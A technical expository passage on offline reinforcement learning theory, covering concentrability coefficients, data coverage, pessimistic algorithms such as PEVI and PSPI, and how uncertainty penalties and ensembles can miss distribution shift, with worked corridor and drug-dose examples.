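A single state-action pair can make the maximum ratio very large. Other coefficients replace C_π in the bound and ignore mismatches that do little or no harm. In the table, w is the density ratio d^π/d^D, b is the Bellman error of a function f in the class, φ is a vector of features, and Σ_π and Σ_D are the averages of φφᵀ under d^π and d^D.

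| Coefficient | Definition | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum ratio, C_π | max w | How often π visits the pair with the largest ratio |
| Second moment | E_{d^D}[w²] | Large ratios at pairs that π very rarely visits |
| Squared Bellman-error ratio | max_f E_{d^π}[b²]/E_{d^D}[b²] | Mismatches where no function in the class has a Bellman error |
| Average Bellman-error ratio | max_f (E_{d^π}[b])²/E_{d^D}[b²] | Those mismatches, and errors that cancel under π |
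| Relative condition number | max_u uᵀΣ_π u/uᵀΣ_D u | Differences between pairs that the features do not capture |
| Mean-feature coefficient | E_{d^π}[φ]ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ E_{d^π}[φ] | Those differences, and how the features vary around their mean under π |

The second moment of w over the log, E_{d^D}[w²], equals the average of w over the visits of π, because w = d^π/d^D. The chi-squared divergence is the mean squared deviation of w from 1 over the log, which equals E_{d^D}[w²] − 1 because w averages 1 there. The average density ratio under π is therefore one plus the chi-squared divergence. A pair with a ratio of a million that π visits once in a million steps adds only 1 to this average.

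For the always-forward policy with γ = 0.9, the three steps contribute 0.1 × 10, 0.09 × 100 and 0.081 × 1,000 to the second moment. The rest of the occupancy falls after the episode ends and contributes about 0.6. The total is about 91.6, less than a tenth of the maximum ratio.

A different refinement, clipping, applies when the learner keeps a separate estimate for each pair. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it for an optimal policy in an environment with S states. Its clipped coefficient replaces the numerator d^π with 1/S wherever d^π is larger. Suppose there are 1,000 states and the policy spends half its time at one pair. For a coefficient of 2, this pair must make up at least 25 percent of the log under the usual definition, but only 0.05 percent under the clipped one. The lower requirement is enough because the bound already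 has to allow for an error of about √(S/n), which can arise when a policy divides its time among S pairs that each have frequency 1/S in the log. A policy that spends all its time at one such pair has an error of about the same size.

### Using the function class

Bellman-error ratios can be smaller than density-based coefficients when the function class restricts where errors can occur. In the complete class of four corridor functions, each of the three wrong functions has a Bellman error at only one step. The squared ratio is still 1,000 because one of these errors is at the third step, but the average ratio is only 81. Replacing C_π with 81 lowers the error bound for the mistaken model from 2.85 to 0.81, which is its exact error.

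If the function class is rich enough that its Bellman errors can take any form, the average ratio becomes the second moment of the density ratio. Jiang and Xie state the same result for the squared ratio, but the squared ratio becomes the maximum density ratio instead. An error that is nonzero only at the state-action pair with the largest density ratio shows this.

Feature-based coefficients can be small even when the maximum ratio is infinite. Suppose the clinic makes one decision per patient, the average reward is a straight-line function of the dose, and the log contains doses of 4 mg and 6 mg equally often. The learner fits a line using the features 1 and (dose − 5).

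| Dose under the new policy | Maximum ratio | Relative condition number | Mean-feature coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 mg | Infinite | 1 | 1 |
| Always 8 mg | Infinite | 10 | 10 |
| 2 mg or 8 mg, equally often | Infinite | 9 | 1 |

No patient in the log received 5 mg, but a line through the results at 4 mg and 6 mg determines the reward there. At 8 mg, an error in the slope has a larger effect, so the coefficient rises to 10. In the last row, a slope that is too high by 0.1 makes the prediction 0.3 too high at 8 mg and 0.3 too low at 2 mg. These errors cancel in the policy's average reward, so its mean-feature coefficient is 1, but the learner would misjudge the difference between the two doses by 0.6. Jiang and Xie note more generally that this kind of coverage guarantees an accurate estimate of π's return, while an accurate value function requires coverage in the squared sense.

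All these numbers depend on the linear model. If 8 mg were toxic, the coefficient would still be 10, and more records at 4 mg and 6 mg would not correct the prediction. Steier (2025) writes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that reliable improvement is impossible with an infinite concentrability coefficient without further assumptions. The linear model is such an assumption, and the small coefficient is trustworthy only to the extent that the model is.

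Many papers instead assume that the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D is well above zero, meaning that the log varies in every feature direction. This ensures coverage of every policy, but a given policy may need only some of those directions. With a separate feature for each state-action pair, the smallest eigenvalue is the frequency of the rarest pair in the log. Its inverse is at least the number of pairs, whereas C_π can be close to 1 in an environment of any size.

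### How the concept developed

The coefficient arose from a mismatch between theory and regression. Early error bounds for value-based methods depended on the largest error at any state, whereas regression minimizes an average of squared errors. Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, considered the older bounds of limited practical use for this reason and derived new ones from average squared errors. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) credits that paper with the first concentrability coefficient. It compares the probability of moving to a state y in one step with the frequency μ(y) of that state in the training data:

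C(μ) = max_{x,a,y} p(y | x, a)/μ(y)

This number is small when transitions are very random. But if μ is uniform over N states and even one transition has probability 1, the number equals N, and the new bound is no better than the old one.

Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, therefore also considered state distributions after multiple steps. For each number of steps m, the coefficient c(m) is the largest ratio between the state distribution after m steps and μ, under any sequence of policies. The bound uses a discounted average of these coefficients. Suppose μ is uniform over N states and every policy permutes the states, so that each state has one predecessor and one successor. Transitions are deterministic, so C(μ) = N, but a uniform starting distribution stays uniform, so the discounted average is 1.

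Munos gives a less artificial example, a chain of N states in which moves to the left or right succeed with probability 0.9. Under a policy that always moves left, probability gradually accumulates at the left end of the chain, but c(m) is at most 1 + 0.9m. With γ = 0.9, the discounted average in the main bound is at most 18.1, even for a chain of a million states.

Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, extended the analysis to continuous states and finite samples, for a learner that can draw transitions from a simulator. They called the discounted average the "discounted-average concentrability of future-state distributions". They also introduced the *inherent Bellman error*, the largest distance between the class and the image of any of its functions under the Bellman operator, which measures how far the class is from completeness. When distances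 are root mean squares, their bound on the loss relative to an optimal policy has the form

loss ≤ (2γ/(1 − γ)²) √C × (inherent Bellman error) + ε

where C is their coefficient and more samples and iterations can make ε as small as desired. The first term remains. With γ = 0.9 and C = 100, it is 1,800 times the inherent Bellman error. Concentrability thus amplifies the shortcomings of the function class as well as sampling noise.

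In *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (2010), Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári replaced the maximum ratio with the square root of the ratio's second moment. In their example, a policy drifts to one end of a chain of N states while the data are uniform. The maximum ratio approaches N and their coefficient approaches √N, from which they infer a large improvement. However, a bound based on squared errors uses the square root of the maximum ratio, which is also √N here, so their coefficient doesn't tighten the bound for a policy that ends up in a single state. It does tighten the bound when large ratios account for a small part of the policy's visits. In the corridor, their coefficient is about 9.6 (√91.6), while the square root of the maximum ratio is about 31.6 (√1,000).

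Chen and Jiang later simplified the definition and improved the bounds. Their coefficient is the largest density ratio at any step under any policy, and their analysis requires a number of records proportional to it. They also showed that the coefficient need not grow with the number of states. Suppose a game has 100 positions and four actions, and the learner sees a random image that identifies the current position. The policy does not affect how often each image appears at a given position, so these probabilities cancel in the density ratio. There is therefore a data distribution with a coefficient of at most 100 × 4 = 400, however many images there are.

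This coefficient depends only on the environment and the data, and Chen and Jiang suggested including the function class as well. Papers now use the same name for definitions of very different strength. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) notes that its positive result can appear to conflict with several impossibility results but does not. The positive result assumes the strongest form of concentrability, whereas the impossibility results assume only the weakest, which depends on the function class.

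Definitions for linear methods have also differed. LSTDQ, a standard method, finds a linear estimate of Q^π by solving a system of equations built from the log. Without Bellman completeness, its error bounds depended on the smallest singular value of the system's matrix, which is hard to interpret when another policy produced the data. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) replaces that value with a feature-dynamics coverage coefficient, which reduces to the standard linear coefficient if the class is also Bellman complete.

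## Must the data cover every policy, or only a good one?

The basic error bound applies to a policy fixed in advance. A learner that uses the logged data to choose its policy can underrate a good policy or overrate a bad one, and each error depends on the occupancy of the policy being misjudged.

### The learned policy's own coefficient

Let f be the learner's estimate of the best achievable Q-function. The greedy policy π_f takes the action with the highest value of f in every state. If π⋆ is an optimal policy and J_f(π) is the return that f predicts for π, the loss splits into three differences:

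J(π⋆) − J(π_f) = [J(π⋆) − J_f(π⋆)] + [J_f(π⋆) − J_f(π_f)] + [J_f(π_f) − J(π_f)]

The middle difference is never positive, because no policy has a higher predicted return than the greedy one. The identity that links return errors to Bellman errors takes care of the other two. With T as the Bellman operator that uses the best next action, Jiang and Xie obtain

J(π⋆) − J(π_f) ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) (E_{d^{π⋆}}[Tf − f] + E_{d^{π_f}}[f − Tf])

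The average under d^{π⋆} is large if f is too low where the optimal policy goes, and the average under d^{π_f} is large if f is too high where the learned policy goes. Training controls only the squared Bellman error on the logged data, so a guarantee based on that error requires a finite concentrability coefficient for both policies.

For example, suppose stopping in the third state of the corridor earns 0.5. The best policy goes forward twice and then stops, for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 2.305. The mistaken model values a third forward step at 1, so the learned greedy policy goes forward again and earns only 1.9. The model is exact everywhere on the optimal path. The bound of 0.81 and the actual loss of 0.405 both come entirely from the step that only the learned policy takes. The largest density ratio is about 111 for the optimal policy and 1,000 for the learned one.

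Jiang and Xie consider coverage of the optimal policy inevitable, since the log must contain some information about good behavior. Coverage of the learned policy is a stranger requirement, because that policy depends on the random errors in the log and nobody knows it beforehand. The usual solution is to assume coverage of every policy the learner could output. For a learner that estimates the return of each policy in a class Π and picks the highest estimate, the guarantee against any comparator policy π_cp in Π is then

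J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≲ (V_max/(1 − γ)) √(max_{π∈Π} C_π log(|F||Π|/δ)/n)

The number of policies |Π| appears because the estimates must be accurate for all candidates at once.

This all-policy coverage can fail in very easy problems. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives an example with two actions in which the behavior policy usually takes the good one. If it does so 99.9 percent of the time, the coefficient is 1.001 for the good action but 1,000 for the bad one. The guarantee depends on the larger coefficient, even though the log has ample data on the good action.

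### Trees and low-rank environments

In some environments, no log could cover every policy. Chen and Jiang use a tree in which each of H steps offers |A| actions, every action leads to a new branch, and only the last step gives a reward. The tree has |A|^H possible last steps. Their frequencies in the log add up to at most 1, so at least one has a frequency of at most 1/|A|^H. Some policy reaches that step with certainty, so the density ratio there is at least |A|^H. With four actions and ten steps, this is about a million. Discounting the occupancy with γ = 0.9 still leaves a ratio of more than 40,000.

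The difficulty lies in the problem, not only in the bound. Suppose the last step of every action sequence pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, except in one sequence, where it pays 1 with probability 1/2 + ε. Finding that sequence amounts to finding the best of |A|^H actions, and Chen and Jiang prove that this takes a number of records proportional to |A|^H/ε². The result holds even if the learner designs the log and has function classes that satisfy realizability and completeness. These classes are not especially large either, since log |F| is only about 14 in the example with four actions and ten steps.

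A particular log can still make the tree easy. If one logged episode in ten follows the best path, no ratio along that path exceeds 10. A learner could then do well if it had a way to avoid being misled by the other branches.

All-policy coverage is more plausible in a *low-rank* environment, where the transition probabilities have the form P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · ψ(s′) for two vectors of length d. The distribution of next states under any policy is then a weighted sum of the d entries of ψ. We can choose d policies whose state distributions combine, with weights between −1 and 1, to give the state distribution of any other policy. Running these d policies equally often, and choosing the last action at random, produces a data distribution with a coefficient of at most d|A|. For d = 10 and four actions, the bound is 40, regardless of the number of states.

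This result shows that a suitable data distribution exists, but an actual log may be very different from it. In *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, Uehara and Sun point out that finding a policy that explores well enough to produce such data is extremely hard in large environments.

### Choosing by lower bound

Pessimism removes the need to cover the learned policy. In a one-step problem, let R(a) be the true average reward of action a, R̂(a) its estimate and b(a) an uncertainty penalty, chosen so that the estimate is very probably within b(a) of the truth. The learner picks the action â with the highest lower bound R⁻(a) = R̂(a) − b(a). If a⋆ is the best action,

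R(a⋆) − R(â) ≤ R(a⋆) − R⁻(â)

≤ R(a⋆) − R⁻(a⋆)

≤ 2b(a⋆)

The first line holds because the true reward of â is at least its lower bound. The second holds because â has the highest lower bound, and the last because R̂(a⋆) is within b(a⋆) of R(a⋆). The penalty of the chosen action does not appear in the last line, so this bound on the loss depends only on how well the log covers the best action.

In the example with one good action and a hundred worthless ones, suppose the learner subtracts a penalty of three standard errors from each estimate. The good action has an estimate of about 0.3 and a penalty of 0.06, so its lower bound is 0.24. The worthless action with the highest estimate has an estimate of about 0.5 and a penalty of about 0.6, so its lower bound is about −0.1. This learner picks a worthless action in about 0.15 percent of logs, compared with more than 99 percent for the greedy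 learner.

The argument requires all the lower bounds to hold at once, because the learner might choose any action. With a penalty of three standard errors and 101 actions, they all hold in about 87 percent of logs. Raising the penalty to 3.3 standard errors brings this to 95 percent. The learner usually succeeds even when a bound fails, because it chooses a worthless action only if that action's lower bound exceeds 0.24, not just 0.

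Pessimism subtracts the same quantity that many online methods add to their estimates as a bonus, to encourage them to try uncertain actions.

### Lower bounds over many steps

With several steps, the obvious lower bound subtracts the basic error bound from the estimated return:

J⁻(π) = J_f̂(π) − c (V_max/(1 − γ)) √(C_π log(|F||Π|/δ)/n)

where c is a constant. By the same three-line argument, the policy with the highest J⁻ would lose at most twice the subtracted amount for the comparator, and C_π for other policies would not matter. In a one-step problem with a single state, the learner can estimate C_π by counting, because it is 1 divided by the frequency of the action. With more steps, it usually has no way to work out C_π, and so cannot compute J⁻.

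Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by working with a set of value functions instead of one estimate. As Jiang and Xie present it, the method has three steps:

1. For each policy π, keep every function in F whose estimated squared Bellman error over the log is below a threshold. This set is the *version space* of π.
2. Use the lowest return that any function in the set predicts as the lower bound for J(π).
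3. Choose the policy with the highest lower bound.

The threshold is proportional to V_max² log(|F||Π|/δ)/n, which is just large enough to keep the true Q^π in the set for every policy, with high probability. The lowest prediction from the set is then no higher than the true return. If the log has little data on part of a policy's path, functions with very different values there all fit the data, so the lower bound falls without the need to calculate a density ratio.

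In the corridor with a reward for stopping, suppose the learner compares two policies that both go forward twice, after which one goes forward again and the other stops. The function class allows a reward of 0 or 1 for the third forward step, and 0 or 0.5 for stopping. Over the log, the mean squared Bellman error is 0.000081 for the wrong forward reward and about 0.00018 for the wrong stopping reward. With a threshold of 0.0001, the learner keeps both possible rewards for going forward but only the correct one for stopping. The lower bounds are 1.9 for going forward and 2.305 for stopping, so the learner chooses the policy that stops. With a smaller log, the threshold might be above 0.00018, in which case both lower bounds would be 1.9 and would not distinguish the two policies.

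Every function in the comparator's version space has a small squared Bellman error over the log, so the basic error bound limits how far the lowest prediction can fall below the comparator's true return. This gives the guarantee

J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≲ (V_max/(1 − γ)) √(C_{π_cp} log(|F||Π|/δ)/n)

This bound uses the comparator's coefficient in place of the largest coefficient in the class, which appears in the bound for the learner that trusts its estimates. Requiring the data to cover only the comparator is called *single-policy coverage*. In the example with two actions, the coefficient falls from 1,000 to 1.001.

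The theorem also requires less of the function class. Realizability must hold for every policy in Π, so that no lower bound is too high, but Bellman completeness is necessary only for the comparator. When completeness fails for a policy, some wrong functions appear more accurate than they are and stay in the version space. They can only reduce that policy's lower bound, which does no harm if the policy is not the comparator.

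Searching all policies in this way is usually impractical, so Xie and colleagues also proposed a faster algorithm, PSPI, which starts from a policy that chooses actions at random. In each round, it finds the function in the current policy's version space that predicts the lowest return, then shifts probability toward the actions with the highest values under this function. At the start of each episode, the final policy selects one of the K rounds' policies at random and follows it throughout. The extra loss from this procedure is proportional to √(log|A|/K), so quadrupling the number of rounds halves it. But PSPI needs completeness for every policy it could produce. Jiang and Xie add that the function with the lowest predicted return is difficult to find with neural networks, and that a practical version of the algorithm uses more standard updates, which the guarantee does not cover.

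Uehara and Sun apply the same idea to models of the environment. Their method, CPPO, fits transition probabilities to the log, keeps all models whose predictions are close to the fitted model's on the logged data, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models. It requires the model class to contain the true transition probabilities, which is generally a stronger requirement than realizability for value functions, but it does not require completeness. The bound does not depend on the number of policies, because the set of models is the same for all of them. It therefore holds even when the comparison policy uses the whole history, which may matter when the log covers such a policy but not an optimal one.

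### Spurious correlation and intrinsic uncertainty

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtract a penalty at each state-action pair instead of finding a lower bound for the whole return. They study episodes of H steps without discounting. At step h, the learner has an estimate Q̂_h of the Q-function and an estimate V̂_{h+1} of the value of the next state. The evaluation error is

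ι_h(s, a) = E[r_h + V̂_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) | s, a] − Q̂_h(s, a)

which is positive where Q̂_h is too low for the values that follow it. The loss of the learned policy π̂ is then exactly the sum of three terms:

- *Spurious correlation*, −Σ_h E_π̂[ι_h], is the overestimation along the learned policy's path.
- *Intrinsic uncertainty*, Σ_h E_π⋆[ι_h], is the underestimation along the optimal policy's path.
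- *Optimization error*, Σ_h E_π⋆[Q̂_h(s_h, π⋆) − Q̂_h(s_h, π̂)], is the estimated advantage of the optimal actions over the learned ones. It is zero or negative if the learned policy is greedy with respect to Q̂.

The numbers for a typical log in the example with 101 actions show how the terms fit together.

| Term | Greedy learner | Learner with a penalty of three standard errors |
|---|---|---|
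| Spurious correlation | 0.5 | −0.06 |
| Intrinsic uncertainty | 0 | 0.06 |
| Optimization error | −0.2 | 0 |
| Loss | 0.3 | 0 |

The correlation is spurious in that the learned policy and the errors both depend on the same log. Errors for the optimal policy are easier to control because that policy does not depend on the log.

Jin and colleagues remove the spurious correlation with a penalty Γ_h(s, a) that they call a *ξ-uncertainty quantifier*. With probability at least 1 − ξ, the error in estimating E[r_h + V̂_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) | s, a] must be at most Γ_h(s, a) for all states, actions and steps at once. An error bar that holds only on average, or only at the logged pairs, does not meet this definition, and penalties used in practice may not meet it either.

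Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), starts at the last step and works backward. At each step it estimates the values, subtracts Γ_h, limits the result to the possible range of returns and chooses the best action. If the penalty is valid, the learned policy's spurious correlation is at most zero, and

loss ≤ 2 Σ_h E_π⋆[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)]

This bound holds without any coverage assumption, but it is large if the log has little data along the optimal path. The logged actions can also come from any source, including a policy that improved while it collected the data, as long as the rewards and next states come from the same environment.

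For a linear MDP with a feature vector φ of length d, Jin and colleagues prove that the following penalty is valid:

Γ_h(s, a) = β √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s, a))

Here Λ_h is the sum of φφᵀ over the records of step h, plus the identity matrix, and β is proportional to dH times the square root of a logarithm. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the penalty for a pair with N records is β/√(N + 1). If the environment is also deterministic, the bound depends only on the record counts along the optimal path. It holds even though the learner doesn't know which path is optimal.

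Jin and colleagues also show that no method can have a much better guarantee than PEVI. For any learning method, there is a linear MDP and a log for which its average loss is at least a constant times the sum of √(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) along the optimal path. PEVI's upper bound on loss is larger than this lower bound by a factor proportional to β.

Subtracting a penalty at individual state-action pairs, however, can take the estimate out of the function class. The analysis therefore usually assumes that the Bellman operator maps every function into the class, not only the functions already in it. Jiang and Xie show that, for a class linear in given features, this is equivalent to assuming a linear MDP with those features.

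Pointwise penalties can also be too cautious, because they do not let errors cancel. In the clinic whose log contains doses of 4 mg and 6 mg, a policy that gives 2 mg and 8 mg equally often has a mean-feature coefficient of 1. Version-space pessimism penalizes the policy only according to this coefficient, whereas PEVI penalizes each dose separately, with a corresponding coefficient of 10. Xie and colleagues report that, for linear functions and a small number of actions, their approach requires fewer records than an earlier penalty-based result, by a factor of order d.

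### From imitation to improvement

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* studies whether one pessimistic method can handle both expert logs, where imitation may be enough, and more varied ones. Its results are in terms of C⋆, the concentrability coefficient of an optimal policy, which is 1 if the log contains only that policy's behavior. The table gives bounds on the average loss for n records and S states, omitting constants and logarithms.

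| Problem | C⋆ | Bound for the pessimistic learner | Lower limit for any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, one state | 2 or more | √(C⋆/n) | √(C⋆/n) |
| One step, one state | Between 1 and 2 | √(C⋆/n) | Exponentially small in n |
| One step, several states | 1 or more | √(S(C⋆ − 1)/n) + S/n | √(S(C⋆ − 1)/n) + S/n |
| Many steps | Below 1 + 1/n | S/((1 − γ)⁴n) | √(S(C⋆ − 1)/((1 − γ)³n)) + S/((1 − γ)²n) |
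| Many steps | 1 + 1/n or more | √(SC⋆/((1 − γ)⁵n)) | √(S(C⋆ − 1)/((1 − γ)³n)) + S/((1 − γ)²n) |

The link to imitation is clearest in the one-step problem with several states. With 100 states and a million records, the bound is about 0.01 for C⋆ = 2, 0.0011 for C⋆ = 1.01 and 0.0001 for C⋆ = 1. In a pure expert log (C⋆ = 1), the learner can go wrong only in states missing from the log, which make up at most a fraction of order S/n of visits. As C⋆ rises, the log can contain more records of other actions, and the learner has to use rewards to distinguish them from the optimal one. The pessimistic learner matches the lower limit throughout this range without knowing C⋆.

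With a single state and C⋆ below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the data distribution, and choosing the most frequent action can beat both pessimism and greedy choice. If the best action's share is 80 percent and the log has 100 records, the expected loss from choosing the most frequent action is at most 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the bound for the pessimistic learner is of order 0.1. A very large penalty would make the pessimistic learner choose the most frequent action too, but would do badly when C⋆ is, say, 6. The paper proves that no single setting of its penalty is optimal in both cases.

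For problems with many steps, the bounds leave a gap when C⋆ is slightly above 1. The paper conjectures that its algorithm is optimal there too, and supports this with an example in which a variant achieves the better dependence on C⋆ − 1.

Imitation is limited because the most common behavior may not be the best. Suppose that in a log of 5,000 records, one action appears in 90 percent of records and has an average reward of 0.1, while another appears in the remaining 10 percent and has an average reward of 0.3. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the penalty is three standard errors, the typical lower bounds are about 0.06 for the common action and 0.17 for the rarer one. The pessimistic learner therefore chooses the rarer, better action, for which C⋆ is 10, while imitation chooses the common one.

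### What the guarantee promises

The comparator does not have to be optimal. Because the version-space bound holds for every policy that satisfies its conditions, it can be read as a trade-off between how good a policy is and how well the log covers it:

J(π̂) ≥ max_π [J(π) − c (V_max/(1 − γ)) √(C_π log(|F||Π|/δ)/n)]

If the log covers only poor policies, the learned policy may also be poor. At a clinic that has always used one ineffective drug, a pessimistic learner can recommend that drug and still satisfy its guarantee.

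Pessimism protects against rarely tried actions that look better than they are, but it can do worse than greedy choice when one of them really is better. Suppose one of the hundred rarely tried actions in the earlier example has a true average of 0.7. With only 25 records, its typical lower bound is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, which is below the well-recorded action's lower bound of 0.24. The pessimistic learner keeps to the well-recorded action, worth 0.3, in about three logs out of four, whereas the greedy learner finds the better action in about four out of five. This is consistent with the guarantee, which only bounds the loss relative to the better action by 1.2.

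Someone replacing an existing system may care most about not making things worse. Jiang and Xie describe a version by Bhardwaj and others that compares each candidate policy π with a reference policy π_ref. It finds the smallest value of J(π) − J(π_ref) in any model consistent with the log and chooses the policy for which this value is highest. The reference policy scores 0 in every model, so the chosen policy scores at least 0. If the true environment is among the models, the chosen policy is therefore no worse than the reference. The behavior policy is a natural reference because its coefficient is 1 when the log consists of its own visits.

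Relying on single-policy coverage is harder when the policy must also satisfy constraints, such as a limit on side effects at the clinic. Many algorithms penalize violations and adjust the penalty as they run. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, explain that each adjustment requires an accurate estimate of the current policy's violations. The log may not cover these intermediate policies, so the algorithms in effect need broad coverage again. Their method searches over density ratios along with policies and needs coverage of only one optimal policy. It assumes a known upper limit on that policy's coefficient, and function classes that contain its density ratio and the Q-functions of all candidate policies.

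## Why can an uncertainty penalty computed from logged data miss the shift?

A pessimistic learner needs good coverage of only one policy, provided its penalties are large enough wherever the learned policy reaches. The learner computes these penalties from the log and can usually test them only on the log, so a penalty can pass the tests and still be far too small in the cases that the learned policy encounters.

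In the one-step problem, let e(a) be the amount by which the lower bound of action a exceeds its true average reward, or zero if the bound holds. If the penalty is valid for the best action, the argument for choosing by lower bound now gives

R(a⋆) − R(â) ≤ 2b(a⋆) + e(â)

The last term depends on the chosen action, and pessimism was meant to remove that dependence from the bound. In a problem with many steps, the corresponding term is an average over the learned policy's occupancy. It can be up to C_π times as large as the same average over the logged data, so the guarantee again depends on how well the data cover the learned policy.

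Count-based penalties avoid this problem when every state-action pair has its own estimate, because they are largest for pairs that the log doesn't contain. But a fitted function's estimate for one pair may come mostly from records of other pairs. Its error then depends on how well those records generalize to that pair, which no count can measure.

### From 5 percent of the log to every visit

Suppose an analyst finds that the penalty is too small in 5 percent of held-out cases from the log, and that the new policy has a concentrability coefficient of 20. Let B be the set of state-action pairs where the penalty is too small. The inequality that Jiang and Xie use to move an average error from one distribution to another holds for any function, including one that equals 1 on B and 0 elsewhere. It gives

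d^π(B) ≤ C_π d^D(B) = 20 × 0.05 = 1

The penalty may therefore be too small for every pair the policy visits. This happens if the policy visits only pairs in B, each 20 times as often as it occurs in the log.

Optimization favors state-action pairs whose values are overestimated by more than the penalty, whereas a policy chosen without looking at the estimates would have no particular reason to select them. Suppose a log contains 20 treatments equally often. One has a true average reward of 0.3 and the others have 0. Each penalty is 0.1, which is large enough to cover the estimation error for 19 of the treatments. The remaining treatment has a true reward of 0, but the fitted function assigns it 0.6. Its lower bound is therefore 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for the best treatment. The learned policy always chooses this one treatment whose penalty is too small, even though the penalty is valid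 for the other 95 percent of the log.

If C_π is 20, guaranteeing that the penalty fails in at most 5 percent of the policy's visits requires a failure rate of at most 0.25 percent on the log. Establishing that rate with 95 percent confidence takes about 1,200 independent held-out records with no failures. For the always-forward policy in the corridor, whose C_π is 1,000, it takes about 60,000. If C_π is infinite, no number of held-out records is enough.

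Conformal prediction, a statistical method with finite-sample guarantees, has the same limit. It uses errors on held-out records to set a threshold that the error on a new record from the same distribution will stay below with a chosen probability. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) uses this method to scale an ensemble penalty for offline learning. The error for each held-out record is |r + γV(s′) − V(s)|, where V is the estimated value of a state, and the threshold covers at least a fraction 1 − δ of these records. Upadhyay describes the result as a scale factor for the task, not a guarantee for each state. The threshold is computed entirely from logged transitions, so it cannot directly measure errors at actions missing from the log.

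### A line fitted to a curve

A penalty can fail as the log grows if the model is misspecified. In the clinic's log of 4 mg and 6 mg doses, suppose the true average reward is now a curve, 0.5 + 0.1x − 0.05x², where x = dose − 5. The reward is 0.35 at 4 mg, peaks at 0.55 at 6 mg and falls back to 0.35 at 8 mg. The learner fits a straight line through the two logged averages and predicts 0.75 at 8 mg.

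If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the line at x is √((1 + x²)/n). The learner subtracts three standard errors and chooses between 6 mg and 8 mg.

| Records | Penalty at 8 mg | Line's error at 8 mg | Typical lower bound at 6 mg | Typical lower bound at 8 mg | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.13 | −0.20 | 6 mg |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 8 mg |
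| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 8 mg |

The penalty shrinks as the log grows because it measures only sampling noise, while the error at 8 mg comes from the shape of the line and stays at 0.40. Above about 560 records, the penalty is smaller than the error. Above about 690, the pessimistic learner typically prefers the worse dose. Held-out records would not reveal the error, however large the log, because the line is correct at both logged doses. About 60 records at 8 mg would be enough to reveal it.

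A richer model would have produced a valid penalty. If the learner adds x² as a feature, the model class contains the true curve. Because x² equals 1 at both logged doses, the learner cannot separate its effect from that of the constant. The penalty that Jin and colleagues use for linear MDPs, β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), therefore stays above 5.6β at 8 mg however many records the log contains. The line and the curve fit the logged averages equally well, so the learner cannot determine from the data which penalty to use.

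### Ensembles that share their errors

Learners that use neural networks often estimate uncertainty by training an ensemble of networks on the same log from different random starting weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures the networks' disagreement as the mean squared distance between each prediction and the ensemble's average. This disagreement is a good guide to their error only if the networks make different mistakes. For example, if straight lines were fitted to resampled versions of the 10,000 dose records, their predictions at 8 mg would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, but every prediction would be too high by roughly 0.4.

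Neural networks are more flexible than lines, but they can still make similar mistakes. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested three networks that predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block. The networks had the same design and shared a fixed image encoder. When the robot took actions unlike those in the training data, the error in the block's predicted position was 2.6 times as large after ten steps, but the networks' disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. Khan and Šiljak suggest that nothing makes such networks extrapolate differently from one another. Their ensemble was small and had much less training than the published model it was based on, so the ratios may not hold for stronger models.

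How an ensemble passes penalties between steps also matters. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) compares two ways of training an ensemble of Q-functions. With independent targets, each network uses its own estimate of the next value, and the learner subtracts the standard deviation across networks at the end. With shared targets, which were common at the time, all networks train on the same pessimistic target: the reward plus γ times a next-step value, computed as the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation.

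Shared targets can turn the penalty into a bonus. With the line through the logged doses, raising the target at 4 mg by 1 lowers the value at 8 mg by 1, because the value at 6 mg stays fixed. If treatment has a second step, and the state after the 4 mg dose has a penalty of 1, then with γ = 0.9 the target at 4 mg falls by 0.9 and the value at 8 mg rises by 0.9. If the 8 mg dose has its own penalty of 0.2, the net effect is a bonus of 0.7. Ghasemipour and coauthors derive this effect for infinitely wide networks, then check it on randomly generated problems with linear models, where at least one state-action pair received a bonus in 221 of 1,000 simulated runs.

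With independent targets, the penalty is a standard deviation, which is never negative, so it can never become a bonus. It can still be smaller than the error, as with the ensemble of lines.

The difference was large in the antmaze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze and receives a reward only near the end. Ghasemipour and colleagues' method, MSG, used 64 networks with independent targets and scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two logs from the largest maze. The best earlier method they compared it with scored 39.6 and 47.5. Versions with shared targets failed completely, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines. Ensembles that needed less computation, such as networks that shared most of their layers, were unreliable on these tasks.

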